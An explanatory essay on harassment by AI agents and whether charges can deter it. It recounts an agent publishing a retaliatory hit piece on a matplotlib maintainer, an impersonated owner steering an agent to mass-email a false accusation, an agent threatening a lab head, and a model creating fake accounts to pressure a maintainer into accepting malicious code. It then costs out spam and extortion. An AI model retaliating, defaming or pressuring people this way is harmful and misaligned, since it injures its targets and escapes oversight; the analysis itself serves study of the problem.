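# Making harassment by AI agents costly enough to stop

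## An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts online, such as by posting or sending email, with little or no human review of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and keeps it running. An agent can look up a named person, write about them and publish the result for very little money. Text meant to shame, threaten or discredit that person is an attack. One possible defence is cost imposition, which means increasing the money, computation, time or risk involved in sending or posting. Engineers have proposed this as a remedy for email spam since the 1990s.

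The best-documented attack by an agent happened in February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name.

### From the rejection to the operator's statement

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model of the operator's choice to messaging accounts, a lasting memory and a computer's command line. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw can keep an agent working unattended by prompting it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and by starting other tasks at set times. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to schedule almost everything this way, including checking for replies on GitHub, the site where programmers share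 and review code. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work, so it already had a place to publish before it attacked the maintainer.

The agent's code swapped one array function for a faster equivalent in three places. The agent reported that this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, calls closing the request routine, because matplotlib requires any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand it. Another reason for closing it was that Shambaugh had written up the problem as an exercise for new programmers, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to fix it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

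The agent then published a second post listing its steps. In MJ Rathbun (2026), *Two Hours of War*, it describes pulling Shambaugh's profile and contribution history from GitHub and finding at least seven accepted changes of the same kind. One of them was a 25% speed-up, and the agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy by comparing it with its own 36%. It then wrote the first post, put it on a public website and linked to it in a comment under the closed request. The link was broken, so it deleted the comment and posted it again. By the agent's account, everything from submitting the code onwards took about two hours, and it listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons.

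The attack accused Shambaugh of prejudice, said he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, and attributed his decision to insecurity. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. Shambaugh published this account on 12 February. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog the same day and added that the agent did appear to be running on OpenClaw.

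With help from a reader, Shambaugh then reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into that period. It also posted an apology within those 59 hours, but the attack stayed online, and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

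Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published. They called the agent a "social experiment" meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They wrote that their own messages were five to ten words long, typically "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. (The denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.) When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account became inactive.

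### The dispute over autonomy

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it. These are the target's personal estimates, though he gives evidence for each.

He cites the agent's speed and round-the-clock activity as evidence that it acted autonomously. The research and two posts of about a thousand words each appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The posts have the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement is misspelled and rambling and uses a different apostrophe character. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to become famous. A troll would probably not have apologised or stopped at one target.

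Most of this is much stronger evidence against the 5% scenario than against the 20% one. The speed, the style and the 59-hour stretch of activity show that a machine wrote and posted the text, but someone could still have asked for it in a single sentence. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting under Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, objected early on that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Shambaugh later said in an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that the attack took up only an hour or two of the 59, and that someone could have been guiding the agent for part of the time.

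The case for a directed attack rests mainly on what the operator has not shown. They are anonymous, gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology, waited six days, and released no logs. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story spread, which suggests a profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks it more likely came from opportunists with no link to the operator. His evidence for a human impostor is the lack of any precedent and a Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

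If the agent did act alone, its instructions need explaining. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a plain-text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. The version the operator released opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but it also says "Don't be an asshole". It contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. Some lines have human spelling mistakes and others read like machine output, and the operator claims not to know when the two headings were added. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some combative lines, the agent added to them, and nobody was watching closely. The agent published a nearly identical copy of the file on its blog, which gives the operator's version some support, though not much, because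 the operator could post there too.

Shambaugh argues that the answer matters little to anyone else, because cheap and untraceable harassment is now possible in either case. That seems right for targets, but the answer matters more when the aim is to deter harassment by raising its cost. A fee might deter an operator who wants to attack somebody, but an operator who never reads what the agent posts would only learn of the fee when the bill came, after the attack.

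### Other documented cases

The closest parallel comes from a laboratory study in which Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. In a further test after the two weeks, Natalie Shapira impersonated the owner (the study's term for the operator) of an agent called Ash. She used a method from an earlier test, which the team summarises on the project's website. She took the owner's display name on the chat service Discord and opened a new channel, where the agent had no earlier conversation to check against.

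Shapira told Ash that a man named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm its owner and all Jews, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. The man does not exist. His name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes recipients were asking what was going on. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension blocked it.

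Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate failure rates, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. In the same study, one agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher framed the request, and Ash refused to publish a fraudulent announcement on Moltbook. The Harasha case adds a third kind of culprit, because an outsider using someone else's name started the attack, not the agent or its operator. The real owner would have paid any charge for sending those emails.

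Few other cases are on record, and they are less and less like the first. *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* (Tangermann) reports that another agent in the study threatened David Bau, the head of the lab, with going to the press. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during a British government security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that harmed a stranger by removing them from a waiting list, which is not a written attack. A reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog said they had deleted a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on it, but nothing confirms the story or shows that the bots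 were agents rather than simple scripts.

There seems to be no count of attacks by agents. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page lists the Shambaugh case as Incident 1373, under a title that includes the word "Allegedly". On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting them. The post's only link was to Shambaugh's account. Matias expects both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common.

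No one has shown that such attacks are widespread. They may still be more common than a list like this suggests, because a case gets onto it only if someone recognises the author as an agent. MJ Rathbun identified itself as one, but an agent posting under an ordinary human name might never be noticed.

### Harassment, defamation and harsh criticism

"Attack" describes a text's purpose, but the legal categories are different. The details vary by country, but defamation generally means a false statement of fact, made to other people, that damages someone's reputation. True statements and plain opinions are not defamation, however much they hurt. Harassment concerns conduct, usually a series of acts aimed at one person that cause serious distress or fear and serve no legitimate purpose, and it can consist entirely of true messages. Criticism can be rude, unfair and personal and still be lawful.

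MJ Rathbun's post does not fit neatly into any of these. Shambaugh calls it defamatory, but much of it is opinion. A court would probably treat "insecurity" and "little fiefdom" as opinion, and the central complaint, that he closed the request because an AI agent had sent it, is close to what happened. The invented details are the most likely to be defamatory. Harassment looks harder to establish, because the agent wrote two posts and a comment in quick succession and then apologised. The case would be stronger if it had continued for weeks. The accusation against "Haman Harasha" is a grave and false claim of fact, so it would be a much clearer case of defamation if he existed.

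A text can also be false and damaging without being an attack. When the news site Ars Technica covered the matplotlib story, it printed quotations that Shambaugh had never written, though nobody was trying to discredit him. The site later admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

These distinctions limit what imposing costs can do. A court can decide which kind a text is, but only after publication, and only if it can find someone to hold responsible. A charge for posting applies before anyone has read the text, so it applies equally to a smear, a fair complaint and an angry but lawful review.

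### The comparison with spam

Spam is the natural comparison because it also burdens other people far more than the sender. A spammer can send another million messages for almost nothing, while the recipients spend time deleting them and mail companies pay to store and filter them. MJ Rathbun's operator paid for some use of a language model and typed a few short messages, while Shambaugh spent hours on a reply and readers had to work out whom to believe. The comparison is older than OpenClaw. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* examines a 2018 proposal that platforms automatically detect likely abuse and, like a spam filter, hold it in a separate folder that the target can open or ignore. Under Shambaugh's post about the operator, one reader suggested instead that projects charge agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for every piece of code they submit,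 which might discourage operators from running them. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would raise the money by extorting it from strangers.

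## How much more it costs to answer an attack than to make one

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this the bullshit asymmetry principle. Shambaugh uses it to explain why sensible readers took the agent's side, since no one can check every claim they read.

Brandolini had measured nothing, but the matplotlib case allows at least a rough estimate. The figure to estimate is the cost ratio: what everyone else spends dealing with an attack, divided by what the attacker spent making it. (Economists studying email spam have compared society's losses with the spammers' revenue instead, but an attack like this one may earn nothing.)

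### What the attacker pays

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, lists $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Each web search costs another cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40 for that model, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor.

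At these prices, writing a 1,100-word post, or about 1,500 tokens, costs 7.5 cents on GPT-6 Astra and less than a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. Research costs more because an agent works in steps, and at each step the model processes again what it has gathered. If the agent fetches a 5,000-token page early and keeps it in context for twenty steps, the operator pays for 100,000 tokens. However, OpenAI gives a large discount on text the model has processed recently, 90% for GPT-6 Astra.

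An attacker's research need not be thorough, either. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five language models write 17,916 phishing emails aimed at 200 real Instagram users, but sent none of them. Ten to fifteen posts per person gave the models enough information, and most of what was useful came from the first five. A typical email used only one or two real facts about its target, and the models made up most of the other names and places. The attack on Shambaugh also mixed real research with invented details.

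Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate that generating one email costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents. That looks too low for GPT-4, the most expensive model they used. Its average email took 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens, which comes to about 1.2 cents at the rates they quote. The discrepancy hardly matters now, because the same email would cost 1.6 cents on GPT-6 Astra and less than 0.02 cents on GPT-6 Luna. None of these figures includes the cost of collecting the posts or getting the email past a spam filter.

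A researched blog post takes more work than a short email. MJ Rathbun's operator released no logs, so nobody else knows how many tokens the attack used. These three cases are assumptions, and they allow for discarded drafts and for the model's own reasoning, which also counts as output:

- **Cheap:** GPT-6 Luna reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000, with no paid searches because it goes straight to the target's public pages, as MJ Rathbun did on GitHub. This costs $0.0075.
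- **Middle:** GPT-6.1 Sol runs ten searches, reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000. This costs 10 cents for searching, 40 for reading and 20 for writing, or $0.70 in all.
- **Expensive:** GPT-6 Astra runs thirty searches, reads a million tokens at full price and writes 50,000. This costs $12.80.

Publishing adds nothing, because many sites host blogs for free.

The operator's own time can easily cost more than the model. If everyone's time is worth $60 an hour, roughly what an American software developer earns, each minute costs a dollar. An operator who never checks the agent's work spends no time. Typing one instruction takes about a minute, and choosing a target, reading the draft and asking for changes might take ten. Adding this time to the cost of the model brings the attacker's total to $0.0075 in the cheap case, $1.70 in the middle case and $22.80 in the expensive one.

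### What everyone else pays

Shambaugh says he spent "hours that same day" drafting his first reply, but he doesn't say how many. Two, four and eight hours seem reasonable as low, middle and high estimates. They exclude the time he spent writing three later posts, talking to reporters and reconstructing the agent's activity.

He was also better prepared than most people would be. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come and hurt him. He had used coding agents, followed the release of OpenClaw, removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. Someone without any of this might spend the first day working out what had happened.

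The time that readers spend is much harder to estimate. Many posts about obscure people probably have no readers who check them. In the middle case, twenty people who know the target or use the project might spend five minutes each. If the story spreads, a thousand people might spend ten minutes each. That is plausible for this case, since Ars Technica's statement about its own coverage drew more than 1,300 commenters. Some of them presumably enjoyed the discussion, so it is debatable whether their time should count.

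The platform's moderators might never look at the post, or might spend fifteen minutes or an hour on a complaint. These figures are also guesses.

The last column of the table shows how the ratio changes when one item goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Cost ratio, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: model and searches | $0.0075 | $0.70 | $12.80 | 350 to 26 |
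| Attacker: operator's time | $0 | $1 | $10 | 510 to 33 |
| Others: target's reply | $120 | $240 | $480 | 140 to 350 |
| Others: readers' checking | $0 | $100 | $10,000 | 150 to 6,000 |
| Others: platform's review | $0 | $15 | $60 | 200 to 235 |

In the middle case, an attack costing $1.70 makes $355 of work for other people, a ratio of about 210. The most expensive attack combined with the least work for others gives a ratio of about 5. The least expensive attack combined with the most work gives 1.4 million, but that figure is implausible because it requires a thousand diligent readers for a post that cost less than a cent. Brandolini's factor of ten is near the bottom of the range.

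The number of readers who check the post changes the ratio most, almost entirely by raising it. An expensive model or an operator who takes some care could lower the ratio by raising the attacker's costs. The hours the target spends matter less than one might expect. The value of time matters somewhat. If everyone's time is worth $15 an hour, the middle ratio is 93.

The ratio also depends on what counts as the cost of the attack. MJ Rathbun was running anyway, so the table includes only the extra cost of the attack. An agent that wakes every half hour for 59 hours wakes 118 times. If it read 20,000 tokens each time, including that reading at GPT-6.1 Sol's price would add $4.72 to the cost of the attack and lower the ratio to 55.

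Scale, by contrast, raises the ratio. Shambaugh worries about one person with a hundred agents. If that person spends one minute instructing them to attack a hundred people, each attack takes a cent's worth of attention, and the ratio rises to 500. This assumes that every attack still gets twenty readers, which is doubtful because people would start to recognise the pattern.

A high ratio means that an attack is cheap relative to the trouble it causes, but lowering the ratio does not necessarily help the target. For example, a $1 charge for posting would lower the middle ratio from about 210 to 130, but Shambaugh would still lose his afternoon if the attacker paid it and posted anyway.

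### Reviewing AI-written reports at curl

The curl project has better figures for a similar burden, although it was not under attack. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and its developers estimate it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws.

In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that three or four of the security team's seven members dealt with each report, and that each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or $90 to $720 at a dollar a minute. If a report cost its sender $1.70, like the attack in the middle case, answering it would cost about 50 to 420 times as much as sending it.

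By early July, only about 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The team was therefore spending 30 to 240 person-hours reviewing reports for each genuine vulnerability. About 20% of the reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, and he suspected AI use in many of the others but couldn't prove it. The project averaged about two reports a week, but eight had arrived in the week before he wrote. Some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

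The bounty encouraged speculative reports because it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws, or about $1,100 each, while an AI-written report cost almost nothing to produce. Stenberg thought that removing the money would make random AI queries less attractive, but he doubted it would stop them completely, because many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a commercial site for handling them, to GitHub. The move turned out to be a mistake, and in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

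The slop then stopped. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April the team was confirming 15 or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many more of the rest described a real bug. Nearly all of the reports now involved AI, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the bounty may have had little to do with the improvement. Stenberg dates the change to March, a month after the rewards ended, and language models were improving quickly at the time. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend in his informal Mastodon poll. They had presumably not all changed their rewards that winter. Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports.

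Better reports did not mean less work. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the project was receiving more than one report a day in May 2026, four to five times the 2024 rate. For a real flaw, the team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, publish an advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. If the estimate from July 2025 still held, seven reports a week would take between 10 and 84 person-hours, compared with 3 to 24 for two reports a week.

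Reports also came in bursts. On one Thursday that month, a public holiday, 18 arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, equates that to two months' worth of reports two years earlier. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

The curl project has since tried to control the flow of vulnerability reports directly. It accepted none in July 2026, a break that Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, calls the "curl summer of bliss". Since 26 October it has asked people to post the less serious reports publicly on GitHub, hoping outsiders will help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this only spreads the work among more people, without reducing the work per report.

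In November, curl received one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service it had asked to join. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, reports that the team confirmed five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but a person had to assess all 45 to find out which. Stenberg also complains that AI-written reports are far too long, even when the problem is simple.

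If attacks follow the same pattern, better models will make them take less effort to produce and more effort to check. A reader can dismiss an obviously machine-made smear in seconds, but has to check a well-researched, mostly accurate one claim by claim. The writing style may not make readers suspicious, either. In a survey that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues ran with 70 people, participants rated the AI-written phishing emails 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails and about 3 for ordinary office emails.

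### Rebuttals written by AI

AI can help the target too, because a reply of 1,100 words costs no more to generate than the attack did. Suppose that Shambaugh spent one of his four hours collecting facts and the other three writing, and that a model could replace the writing with fifteen minutes of checking a draft. In the middle case, the total cost to everyone else would fall from $355 to about $191, and the ratio from 210 to 112. If each of the twenty readers also asked a chatbot and spent one minute instead of five, the ratio would fall to about 65. On these assumptions, AI could remove more than two-thirds of the asymmetry, as long as the reply and the chatbots' answers were right.

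There is good evidence that AI-written corrections can change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

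A smear is harder to answer than a conspiracy theory, for two reasons. The participants had agreed to a conversation, but someone who skims an attack will often never see a reply. Most of the conspiracy theories were also well known, so the model could draw on a large public record, while no comparable record exists of why a volunteer closed a request on GitHub.

Short verdicts attached to a claim take less effort to read, but they did worse in an experiment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, yet the people who saw its verdicts did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did help. People believed true headlines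 less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

That version of ChatGPT was much weaker than current models, which should make far fewer outright mistakes. In this experiment, an "unsure" verdict made false claims more believable. That result seems more likely to hold for current models, because "unsure" will often be the only honest verdict on a claim about a private person's motives.

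### What a cheap draft does not fix

A model can only work with the evidence it has. Some of Shambaugh's defence was public, such as matplotlib's rule that a human must stand behind new code. He had to supply other parts himself, including how long he had spent writing up the task. No document can show that he did not feel threatened by the agent. Without such facts, a model may write a weak reply or invent something that sounds right.

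Ars Technica published invented quotations from Shambaugh in an article that was not even hostile to him, which shows how easily this happens. In one, he supposedly warns that "Communities built on trust and volunteer effort will need tools and norms". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter Benj Edwards took responsibility, explaining that he had been ill and in a hurry and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog as a direct quotation. Shambaugh had already suggested that a chatbot may have made up plausible quotations because it could not open his blog, which blocks AI tools. He had spent some time trying to turn the block off but could not work out how.

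Ars Technica withdrew the article on the day it appeared, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later apologised. The retraction led some people to assume that the story of the attack itself was false, so Shambaugh had to ask the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it. He still regards the episode as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the people responsible answered for it, whereas nobody could hold the agent accountable in that way.

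A rebuttal also has to reach the people who read the attack. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post rather than to his own account or the full discussion on GitHub. His figure is an impression rather than a count, and people who comment are not typical readers. Those who shared the agent's post may also have agreed with it already. Some who sided with the agent may have known all the facts and still thought that a project should judge code on its merits, as one commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued. Even so, the pattern he describes is what one would expect if many people read only one side.

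Timing makes this worse. The agent finished in about two hours, and Shambaugh, who was unusually quick, replied the same day. A person who learns of an attack months later, perhaps after losing a job offer, could write a perfect reply within minutes and still be too late. Even a correction that people read and accept may not undo all the damage. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "continued influence effect", in which people keep using a claim in their reasoning after accepting that it is false.

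Search engines and chatbots may also have access to only part of the record. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, they often broke off the conversation, which he attributed to safety filters reacting to a sensitive subject. Two readers of his blog suggested a more specific reason why Anthropic's Claude stopped. All over the agent's GitHub pages, people had posted a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. If they are right, the phrase also kept Claude from reading the discussion that supports Shambaugh's account. His own block on AI tools could have a similar effect, because a chatbot that can open the attack but not his reply can repeat only the attacker's version.

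## When a price deters an attacker

A charge for access, unlike a rebuttal, could stop an attack from appearing, but only if it deters the person behind the attack. That depends on how much the attack is worth to that person, which the cost ratio does not measure.

### The decision rule

A person who sends messages for gain will send one more as long as it is worth more to them than it costs. In symbols, they go ahead if

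*v* > *c* + *t*

where:

- *v* is the value the sender expects from one more message, in dollars. For a message that asks for money, *v* = *p* × *g*, where *p* is the chance that it brings in a payment and *g* is what the sender keeps from that payment.
- *c* is what it costs the sender to produce and send the message, including their own time.
- *t* is the imposed cost, such as a fee, the price of some computation, the expected loss of a deposit, or a legal penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

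The charge *t* must be at least *v* − *c* to stop the message. Suppose one recipient in 100,000 pays and the sender keeps $40. Then *v* is 0.04 cents. If sending costs 0.01 cents, the sender still makes 0.01 cents per message when the charge is 0.02 cents, but loses 0.01 cents when it is 0.04 cents.

*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) applies the same rule to email, but only to a spammer who is rational and wants money. The rule also leaves out the cost of getting started. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) includes this cost in a formula for computer crime, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. A charge that is too small to make each message unprofitable can therefore still stop a whole campaign. Suppose the spammer in the example needs $10,000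 of preparation to send 50 million messages. Before subtracting that preparation, they earn $15,000 without a charge, so they go ahead. With the charge of 0.02 cents they would earn only $5,000, which is less than the preparation costs, so they would not start.

### What a spam email is worth

Because spammers do not publish their accounts, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured their sales from inside Storm, a botnet (a large set of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge). Storm's master servers sent instructions to the infected machines through intermediaries called proxies. The instructions contained an email template, a list of addresses and a list of web links to insert. The researchers infected eight virtual machines, which Storm then used as proxies, and ran software on them that replaced the spammers' links with links to their own copy of the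 advertised pharmacy's website. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so the experiment added no spam.

Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping cart, but they got an error page when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale. Most of the requests came from automated visitors that security companies send to such sites, and the researchers filtered these out.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the machines tried to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million attempted emails. Their orders came to $2,731.88.

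That is $7.86 per million emails. A spammer would normally have kept about half, because such pharmacies paid commissions of 40 to 50%, so *v* was about $3.93 per million, or 0.0004 cents per email. Hiring someone to send the emails cost a little under $80 per million, about twenty times *v*, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost money even without an extra charge.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves, partly because the spam went to the same kinds of addresses as the emails that spread Storm. If so, their main expense was the work of two or three good programmers, and each additional email cost them almost nothing. They would have lost money on each additional email if the charge were above 0.0004 cents, or above 0.0017 cents if it applied only to emails that a server accepted. If they also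 owned the pharmacy, they kept more of each sale, and these limits could be up to twice as high.

With only 28 sales, chance alone makes the result uncertain by around 40%, and some of the buyers might not have completed their purchase. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Laurie and Clayton had earlier used newspaper reports to tentatively estimate a response rate of 0.003%, about 370 times the rate Kanich and colleagues found. At that rate, the same campaign would have made more than 10,000 sales, and the charge needed to stop it would have been about 0.15 cents per email. That charge would still cost someone who sends ten emails a day only about $5.50 a year.

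In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because the estimate compares American losses with worldwide revenue. In an earlier working paper, they calculated $100 of harm per dollar of profit, three times their ratio for car theft.

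The revenue estimate fits the Storm figures. Kanich and colleagues quote an estimate of 120 billion spam emails a day, and at that volume $200 million a year is $4.57 per million emails. The match is not independent confirmation, because Rao and Reiley relied on researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations.

Spam is a good candidate for a charge because the charge only has to exceed the spammer's gain, which is about a hundredth of the harm. Harassment may do as much harm per dollar spent, but the attacker's gain can be far larger than any fee a website's operator would want to set. A per-message charge would also have applied 12 million times for each sale the pharmacy spammer made, but only once to MJ Rathbun's post.

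### Extortionists

An extortionist is the attacker most like a spammer, because both want money. Sextortion spam threatens to send a compromising video, which does not exist, to the recipient's contacts unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) traced the money sent to the Bitcoin addresses in 4.3 million of these emails. After removing transfers that did not look like victims' payments, they found at least $1.3 million in 2,252 payments over eleven months.

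They could not measure the response rate, because they did not know how many emails the spammers had sent in all. For the costs, they assumed that the spammers rented a botnet at $10,000 a month for 100 million emails. If the spammers used all of that capacity, they sent 1.1 billion emails, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Pharmacy spam | Sextortion spam |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 348 million (counted) | 1.1 billion (assumed) |
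| Payments | 28 | 2,252 |
| Average payment | $98 | $578 |
| Sender's income per million emails | $3.93 | $1,182 |
| Sender's cost per million emails | almost nothing with their own botnet | $100 |
| Charge per email that removes the profit | 0.0004 cents | 0.11 cents |

On these figures, a threat earned about 300 times as much per email as an advertisement, but a charge of one cent per email would have stopped both.

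Language models could make extortion more profitable by tailoring each threat. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have had to choose between generic attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few, and that language models let them tailor attacks to many people. In one of their tests, a model searched the published emails of employees at the energy company Enron and, without human help, found an executive who was having an affair with a colleague. In 2025, they thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts the cost of one automated extortion run at about $0.70 and predicts that smaller victims will become worth pursuing.

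If victims pay $578 on average, an attack that costs $0.70 breaks even when one in 825 of them pays. With an added charge of $1 per attack, one in 340 must pay. If the demand is $10,000, as in a blackmail scenario that Shambaugh imagines, one in 5,900 is enough even with the charge.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people give in to a tailored threat. The sextortion spammers did not ask for more money when an email included the recipient's password or phone number, although these details should have made the threat more convincing. Their pricing is weak evidence about whether the details worked, because they reused the same Bitcoin addresses across campaigns and so could not easily tell which emails had brought in the money.

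### People with a grudge

Someone with a grudge may want only to see the target suffer, so *v* is what that satisfaction is worth to them. The prices people charge for harassment give some idea of the amount. Swatting means making a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home or school. Vice reported in 2023 that an account called Torswats charged $50 for a call that would lead police to handcuff the victim and search the house, and $75 to close a school.

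Alan Filion, a Californian teenager, ran the account. According to the Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* (2025), he made more than 375 swatting and threat calls in about a year and a half, "for both profit and recreation". He had been swatting people before he turned it into a business, so he evidently found it worth doing without being paid. Just Security describes a group called Purgatory that now also commits crimes for hire, including swatting, after the arrest of several leading members in 2024.

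These advertised prices do not show how many people paid them. A police raid is much worse than a blog post, so a customer might pay less for the post. On the other hand, anyone who pays for swatting also risks prosecution, so the swatting must be worth more than $50 to them.

If a post is worth $50 to its author and costs $1.70 to make, as in the middle case of the earlier estimate, the charge has to exceed $48.30 to deter the author. That is about twelve million times the charge that would have stopped one of Storm's pharmacy emails.

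A smaller charge might still limit how often the person posts, because the satisfaction probably wears off. Suppose the first post is worth $50 to them, and the next four are worth $20, $8, $3 and $1. Without a charge they write four. A $5 charge reduces this to three, and a $20 charge to one. These values are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever repetition makes an attack less satisfying. The charge would spare the target some of the later posts, but not the first.

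### Coordinated campaigns

The organiser of a harassment campaign tries to make an attack look like the opinion of many people. A thousand hostile posts look like a consensus, whereas ten look like a quarrel, so one more post may be worth almost nothing by itself. The organiser therefore has to compare the value of an apparent consensus with the cost of all the posts needed to create it.

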